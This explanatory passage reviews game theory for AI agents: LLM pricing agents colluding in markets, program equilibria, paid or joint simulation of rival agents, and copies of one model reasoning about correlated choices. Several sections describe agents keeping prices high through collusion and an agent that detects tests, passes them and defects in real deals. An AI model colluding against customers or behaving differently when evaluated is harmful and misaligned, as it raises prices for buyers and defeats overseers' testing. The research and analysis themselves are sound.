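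Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, also found that penalties reduced collusion more than instructions did. In their market, two companies chose how much of each product to sell, and could collude by specialising in different products. A written ban on collusion had no reliable effect, but a published system of sanctions, which software enforced during the game, cut severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%.

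Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, simulated auctions in which language models acted as buyers and sellers. The sellers colluded significantly more when they could message each other, and less under regulatory oversight.

### Do sellers with the same model collude more?

Sharing a model could help sellers collude even if neither learns anything about the other. Suppose two sellers follow the same model's advice in the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, and the model is then retrained toward whichever price earned more. If it advises each seller independently, low prices earn more on average, so retraining would make high prices rarer. If it always gives both sellers the same recommendation, a high price earns each of them 3 and a low price earns 1, so retraining would make high prices more common.

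Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, analyse a richer version, in which the model's outputs can vary in how consistently they follow its underlying preference. Below a critical level of consistency, prices always become competitive. Above it, both competitive and collusive prices are stable, and the model's initial preference determines which prevails. Configuring a model to give reproducible answers could therefore make collusion more likely. Retraining less often can also preserve collusion, because a large batch of results averages out chance runs of low prices that might otherwise shift the model toward competition.

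The experiments give only limited support to the idea that sharing a model increases collusion. Lee's most varied market was less collusive than the average single-model market, and Keppo and colleagues found that pairing a language model with Q-learning nearly eliminated high prices. But Lee found no significant difference between mixed and single-model markets overall. Lee also reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found similar levels of collusion whether paired models came from the same company or different ones. Agrawal and colleagues found that mixed groups of sellers were not always less collusive.

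A shared model is neither necessary nor sufficient for collusion. Sellers with different models often kept prices high, while four copies of GPT-5 Nano never settled on a profitable price. Differences in goals and information seem to matter more than who developed the model.

These comparisons may understate the effect of similarity, because models from different companies learn from overlapping text and often make the same mistakes. Even the two model sizes that Keppo and colleagues tested were probably both distilled from the full R1, since that is how DeepSeek made its models of those sizes. Their 21% result may show that two models distilled from the same model can collude almost as well as identical models.

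A direct test would train one company's pricing model on another's outputs and compare market prices before and after. None of these studies did this, and Fish and colleagues ensured that their agents' queries did not enter later training data. But they raise the possibility that future models could learn to keep prices high from public documents about collusion, including research papers and court cases. Rival developers who train on the same documents could then produce agents that collude more readily, even if none copied another's model.

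## Where standard game theory fits AI players badly

The pricing studies treat sellers as separate players who choose independently, even when every seller runs the same model. Game theorists usually assume this independence. They also assume that each player has stable preferences, remains the same individual throughout, keeps its reasoning private, is rational, and knows that the other players are rational too. People don't fully meet these assumptions either, but an owner can copy software, retrain it, wipe its memory or publish its code, and each of these changes the game. Some of the changes make AI players harder to predict, while others let them cooperate where ordinary players would defect.

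### Unstable preferences and short lives

A best response exists only if a player ranks outcomes consistently, and language models don't always. Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026) cites a study in which four frontier models changed a moral judgement in 0% to 22% of cases when only the order of the considerations changed. The character descriptions that changed cooperation so much in the repeated prisoner's dilemma cause the same problem, because no single payoff table can describe a model whose play depends on formatting.

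Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, warned that some AI systems might follow a network of rules of thumb that a utility function can't easily capture. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) gives a reason for more optimism. Developers build AI systems to pursue objectives, and economists already describe people and firms as pursuing objectives, although machine learning makes an AI system's objectives harder to interpret than they were in early systems. The problem is probably smallest where an owner supplies a clear payoff, such as a pricing agent's profit. A negotiating agent that has to weigh price, delay and goodwill with little guidance could more easily act inconsistently.

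An AI player may also be replaced before it can be punished. Suppose a company replaces its negotiating model with probability 0.6 after each deal, and its rival treats every new model as a stranger. A model that cares only about the deals it handles has a *δ* of 0.4, below the 1/2 that grim trigger requires with the payoffs used here (3, 0, 5 and 1). If the rival instead holds the company responsible for what its old models did, the company's *δ* can stay close to 1, so the two companies can still sustain cooperation.

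### Developer, user, model or copy

*Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2026) treats whoever deploys an agent as the player. In its example, two parties to a contract each choose a costly or a cheap model to bargain for them. Party 2 can also add a tool that looks up market prices and strengthens its position. Party 1 picks the column, party 2 picks the row, and party 1's payoff is listed first in each cell.

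| | Party 1: costly model | Party 1: cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| **Party 2: costly model** | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| **Party 2: cheap model** | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| **Party 2: costly model and tool** | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| **Party 2: cheap model and tool** | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Party 1 always does better with the cheap model, and party 2 always does better with the cheap model and the tool, so each gets 3.90. Both would have done better with costly models and no tool. If the platform that hosts the bargaining bans the tool, both parties still choose cheap models, but their total payoff rises from 7.80 to 8.47. Party 2's payoff falls slightly, to 3.85, so it would have a reason to oppose the ban. The players here are the two parties, not the models, whose bargaining appears only as payoffs. These payoffs were invented for this example, but researchers can also estimate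 them from recorded games.

The answer changes again when one model acts for both sides. Let two copies with the same instructions play the prisoner's dilemma, each cooperating with probability *x*. Each side then averages

1 + 3*x* − *x*²,

which is highest when *x* = 1. A developer who sets *x* for both copies faces no dilemma and can simply make them cooperate. Two users who each instruct their own copy are back in the ordinary game, where each gains by ordering its copy to defect. If the users are rival sellers, their customers should hope that the users have the last word, because a developer who makes every copy cooperate would keep prices high without any agreement between the sellers.

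### Programs that read each other's code

Tennenholtz studied another form of delegation in 2004. In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other player's code before choosing a move. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, so neither player can gain by submitting a different program.

The simplest cooperative program compares the opponent's code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the program defects and that player gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the players meet only once. Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem. As stated in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), it says that program equilibria can produce any payoffs that independent random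 moves could produce, as long as each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1.

Cooperation that depends on comparing code is fragile, because two companies could write programs that behave identically but defect against each other over a one-line difference. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more robust program in 2019. It cooperates outright with a small probability *ε*. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's simulated move.

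When two of these bots meet, the first may simulate the second, which simulates the first, and so on. With *ε* = 0.05, the chain ends after 19 simulations on average, when one of the simulated bots cooperates outright. The bot that was simulating it copies that move, and cooperation passes back up the chain to the real players, who get 3 each. A program that always defects does much worse. The bot cooperates with it 5% of the time and otherwise copies its defection, so the defector gets

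0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2.

The bot gets 0.95 in that game, only slightly less than the 1 it would get from mutual defection.

An opponent that defects only occasionally gains 2 from each defection. But the bot's simulations show defections as often as real play does, and the opponent loses 3 each time the bot copies one. Defecting is therefore unprofitable if 3(1 − *ε*) is at least 2, that is, if *ε* is at most 1/3. The same arithmetic gave tit for tat its threshold of *δ* = 2/3. The bot is in effect playing tit for tat with the earlier rounds simulated.

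With three players, the method may never finish. A bot that simulates both opponents 95% of the time starts 1.9 new simulations on average, and each of those starts 1.9 more. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which sets how many levels of simulation to run. They also prove that without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation can't reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem.

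Another kind of program cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two such programs cooperate with each other if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each has to prove something about the other's search. This follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If it were provable, both searches would succeed and both programs would cooperate, so the theorem guarantees that a proof exists.

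A more trusting version cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues settled what happens when the two versions meet, at least for the proof system they used, in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026). Neither program finds the proof it searches for, so the cautious one defects, the trusting one cooperates, and the trusting one's owner gets a payoff of 0.

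### When the code is secret

Rival AI companies don't show each other their models' weights, and sharing them might not help much because, as Cooper and colleagues note, it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Conitzer said in a 2023 talk that cooperation through readable code was still "very theoretical and probably very brittle".

Language models may offer a looser substitute for proofs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses them as approximate interpreters of another player's policy. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs that could read each other's code, and found both cooperative and deceptive strategies. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the program could be a prompt that a language model interprets. Two companies could then exchange prompts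 for a publicly available model and keep everything else secret, but each would have to trust that the other had deployed the prompt it disclosed.

Duclaux and colleagues explain why that trust matters. They prove that if each player can make its program do anything without changing what the other side observes, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means both players defect. Partial information helps only if it reveals something about how the program will behave. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium.

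A company that tests a rival's agent through its public interface gets this kind of partial information. If the agent can distinguish a test from a real deal, it can pass every test and still defect in real deals. An agent that can't tell the difference could also pass by luck. For example, an agent that defects in a random 1% of situations has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests.

### Paying to simulate a rival

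Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study a case where only one player can simulate the other, and has to pay to do so. In their main example, a company called Bobble offers Alice an AI assistant to manage her $100,000 savings. If the assistant is honest, Alice and Bobble share a profit of $50,000. If Bobble has told it to cheat, Bobble takes the whole $150,000. Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the assistant's code first and see what it will do, then trust it only if it is honest. The table gives payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

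| | Assistant is honest | Assistant cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts it** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks away** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice simulates it first** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the option to simulate, Alice walks away. With it, both sides randomise in one equilibrium. Bobble cheats 7% of the time, so the average loss a simulation prevents (7% of $100,000) equals its cost. Alice trusts the assistant without checking one time in six, so cheating earns Bobble an average of $150,000/6 = $25,000, the same as honesty. Alice averages $16,250 and Bobble $25,000. Alice walking away also remains an equilibrium, because checking isn't worth its cost to her if Bobble is likely enough to cheat.

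Cheaper simulation doesn't make Alice simulate more often. At $3,500 she would still simulate five times in six, because that rate keeps Bobble indifferent between cheating and not cheating, but Bobble would cheat only 3.5% of the time. If simulation cost more than $20,000, she would walk away again.

Simulation helps here because lack of trust is the only obstacle. Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulator makes its best response to what it learns, so simulation would achieve nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, where the best response is always to defect. Simulation can also hurt the simulator. If Alice is known to simulate every time, Bobble can commit to a move and count on her to respond to it, which makes Bobble the leader in a Stackelberg game. In other games, simulation hurts both players because their cooperation depends on the simulated player's privacy.

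The example assumes an accurate simulation that the assistant can't detect. Suppose Alice's simulation mistakes a cheating assistant for an honest one with probability *e*. Even if she simulates every time, cheating is worth 150*e* to Bobble. When *e* is above 1/6, this exceeds 25 and the trust breaks down. This matters for rivals with secret weights, because a student distilled from a rival's model is a rough simulator of it. It may predict the rival's ordinary answers well but be wrong about the rare situations in which the rival would gain by cheating.

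### A player that may be simulated

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) give both players a shared device that simulates the two of them in the same situation and shows them the result before they move. One layer of simulation is not enough to produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Players who have watched a simulation know that they are real and that nobody will react to their move, so they defect.

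The simulated players therefore get a device too, as do the players they simulate. Each time, the device has a small chance, say 5%, of not running, so the chain eventually stops. The players at the deepest level move without seeing anything. Those one level up see these moves before choosing their own, and so on until the real players see the complete record. Only the real players' moves affect payoffs, and everyone cares only about those payoffs.

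A player cannot tell which level it is on when it moves. Whatever record it sees, the chance that it is real is 5%. If both players use grim trigger and the record so far shows only cooperation, cooperating gives a payoff of 3. Defecting gives 5 if the player is real, but if it is simulated, the real players will see the defection and both defect, for a payoff of 1. The average payoff from defecting is again 1.2, so cooperating is better.

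Kovarik and colleagues prove that, for any game, this arrangement is strategically equivalent to a repeated game in which *δ* is the probability that the device runs. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and the real game to the last. Grim trigger's threshold of 1/2 therefore still applies, so it can sustain cooperation even if the device does not run on up to half of attempts. The drawbacks of repetition also remain, since mutual defection is still an equilibrium and grim trigger can also enforce unfair outcomes.

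Building such a device for two rival companies would require someone both sides trusted to run both agents in a simulation good enough to fool them. The paper discusses the objection that a capable agent might find an experiment that exposes the simulation. One-sided versions are easier to imagine. Conitzer and Oesterheld suggest that a financial regulator could put copies of trading agents into a simulated exchange and fine their owners real money for forbidden strategies. An agent that can't tell the simulation from the real exchange might then avoid those strategies in both.

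### Similar models and correlated choices

Two copies of a model with the same prompt assign the same probability to every move, so they tend to choose alike even if neither can observe the other. Rival companies' models may also choose alike, to a lesser extent, because they learned from overlapping data and often share errors. Even exact copies can choose differently, because software draws each answer at random. Copies that each cooperate 70% of the time make the same move in only 58% of games (0.7² + 0.3²).

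Decision theorists disagree about whether a player should take this correlation into account. Causal decision theory evaluates an option only by its effects. One player's choice can't change the other's, so defection is always better under this theory. Evidential decision theory evaluates an option by the outcome the player should expect given that it chose that option. If the other player makes the same choice with probability *m*, cooperation has an expected payoff of 3*m* and defection has one of *m* + 5(1 − *m*) = 5 − 4*m*. Cooperation is then better when *m* is above 5/7, or about 71%.

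The philosophical dispute goes back to Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. In it, a very reliable predictor has put a large prize in a closed box only if it predicted that the player would leave a smaller prize behind. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) treats a prisoner's dilemma as a problem of this kind. Two employees can each send the other $1 million or keep $1,000 for themselves. Evidential reasoning favours sending the money if *m*, the probability that both make the same choice, is even slightly above 50%. The paper assumes that neither employee knows much about how the other makes decisions, which is reasonable for two colleagues but not for two copies of one model.

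The dispute also affects an agent that may be in a simulation. Suppose an opponent simulates the agent once, with probability 1/2, before the real game. Some philosophers say that an agent about to move should assign probability 1/2 to never being simulated, because that was the chance before anything happened. Others say 1/3, because a simulated agent moves twice, once in the simulation and once in the real game, so on average only one in three moves is made by an agent that is never simulated. According to Conitzer and Oesterheld, both answers can lead to good decisions, roughly speaking, if the agent combines 1/3 with causal decision theory or 1/2 with evidential decision theory.

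### What language models do with a similarity score

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play a single prisoner's dilemma after reading a score from 0% to 100% for how similar they were to the other player. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. With a score, six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.

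GPT-5.4 mini defected even at a score of 100%, often reasoning that it had no control over the other player, as a causal decision theorist would. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, where it did so 70% of the time, but it never cooperated at 100%. These rates are rough because each is based on ten answers.

The models also disagreed about what the score meant. Most often they assumed that a player who didn't make the same choice would defect. With the payoffs used here, cooperation is then worth 3*s* at similarity *s* and defection is worth 1, so cooperation is better above 33%. A few assumed that such a player would make the opposite choice, which gives the threshold of 71% found above. At a score of 50%, two evidential reasoners could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

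The assumption of common knowledge of rationality fits AI players awkwardly. In the service-quality game from the first section, both agents end up at quality 0 because each can count on the other to reason in the same way. An agent that knows only that its opponent is rational can't tell whether the opponent uses causal or evidential reasoning, or how it interprets a score. Training may also change how an agent reasons. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that more capable models had more favourable attitudes to evidential decision theory.

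Kundu and colleagues define a new kind of equilibrium to describe the models that did respond to similarity. A player who considers changing its strategy assumes that the other will make the same change with probability *b* and otherwise keep its current strategy. This is a Nash equilibrium at *b* = 0, while at *b* = 1 the players must choose whatever is best for both when they act alike. In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is the only equilibrium when *b* is above 1/2. With the payoffs used here, *b* has to be at least 2/3, for the same reason as with tit for tat.

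A similarity score is useful only if it measures something relevant, and the models were bad at checking this. They responded much the same way whether the score supposedly came from moral dilemmas, personality tests or expert-level exam questions. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 discounted meaningless scores based on random coin tosses or die rolls, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when the score was 100%. A company could exploit this by giving a rival's agent a made-up score and then defecting.

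Real similarity scores also depended heavily on the method. When Kundu and colleagues measured similarity by how often two models gave the same exam answers, the models almost always defected. When they measured it by agreement on moral dilemmas or personality tests, the models achieved about 72% of the gain from full cooperation. Neither kind of agreement directly measures whether two models will make the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma, which is what evidential reasoning requires.

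### Does AI need a new game theory?

In an April 2025 interview with WIRED, Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who was then on OpenAI's board, called for a new kind of game theory for AI agents. Conitzer and Oesterheld want new work on the foundations. They point out that program equilibrium covers only how people should choose which programs to submit, not how an agent should reason when it faces a copy of itself or may be in a simulation. Agents also won't necessarily find a cooperative equilibrium when one exists. In experiments, standard learning algorithms ended in mutual defection in both program games and repeated games.

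Others see less need for a new theory. Kovařík and colleagues, including Conitzer and Oesterheld, write in their paper on costly simulation that the theorems of traditional game theory will still hold when the players are machines, but they expect researchers to model different situations. Most of the work on AI players supports this view. Program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium between the programs' owners, costly simulation adds one more option to an ordinary game, and recursive joint simulation is equivalent to a repeated game.

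The strongest case for new theory comes from games between copies of the same AI system. In a Nash equilibrium, no player would gain by changing its choice while the others' choices stay fixed, but an evidential reasoner facing its own copy doesn't treat the copy's choice as fixed when it considers changing its own. Players without stable preferences pose a different problem, because standard game theory starts from payoffs and can't be applied until someone finds payoffs that fit.

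Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that developers design and train AI systems as if each were alone in its world. They say this approach rests on three hidden assumptions: the system's behaviour doesn't affect its environment, the environment after release resembles the training data, and other agents are things to predict rather than players who respond. In one of their scenarios, competing reservation agents learn to make phantom bookings, and restaurants respond by overbooking. Every agent does its job, yet tables stay empty while hundreds of people can't get one. When a system exploits a pattern more heavily, others have more reason to change their behaviour, so the pattern disappears sooner. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, likewise argue that building well-behaved models one at a time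 isn't enough.

Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a capable system can't simply predict how others will respond, because a new system creates situations with no precedent in the data, and people and machines adapt to the predictions themselves. They also argue that competition weeds out uncooperative systems when the same identifiable partners keep meeting, but that AI agents are often anonymous and their owners can retrain them.

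Players' awareness of each other can be bad for everyone else. In the invented two-firm market from the first section, the price was lower when the firms ignored their own effect on it. Trivedi and colleagues cite collusion between pricing algorithms as a harm that comes from treating a game as a problem for one player, but the algorithms that Calvano and colleagues tested did more harm when they could remember and respond to each other's prices. Trivedi and colleagues can reply that they define cooperation as the way a society reaches good outcomes, which may include competition between firms. But that definition is so broad that a developer can't use their argument to decide whether a particular agent should pay more or less attention to its rivals.

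Their most practical proposal is to test AI systems against opponents that adapt, rather than on fixed sets of questions. Secrecy limits this too, because a developer can run its agent against the models rivals sell today, but not against the ones those rivals will train after seeing how the agent behaves.
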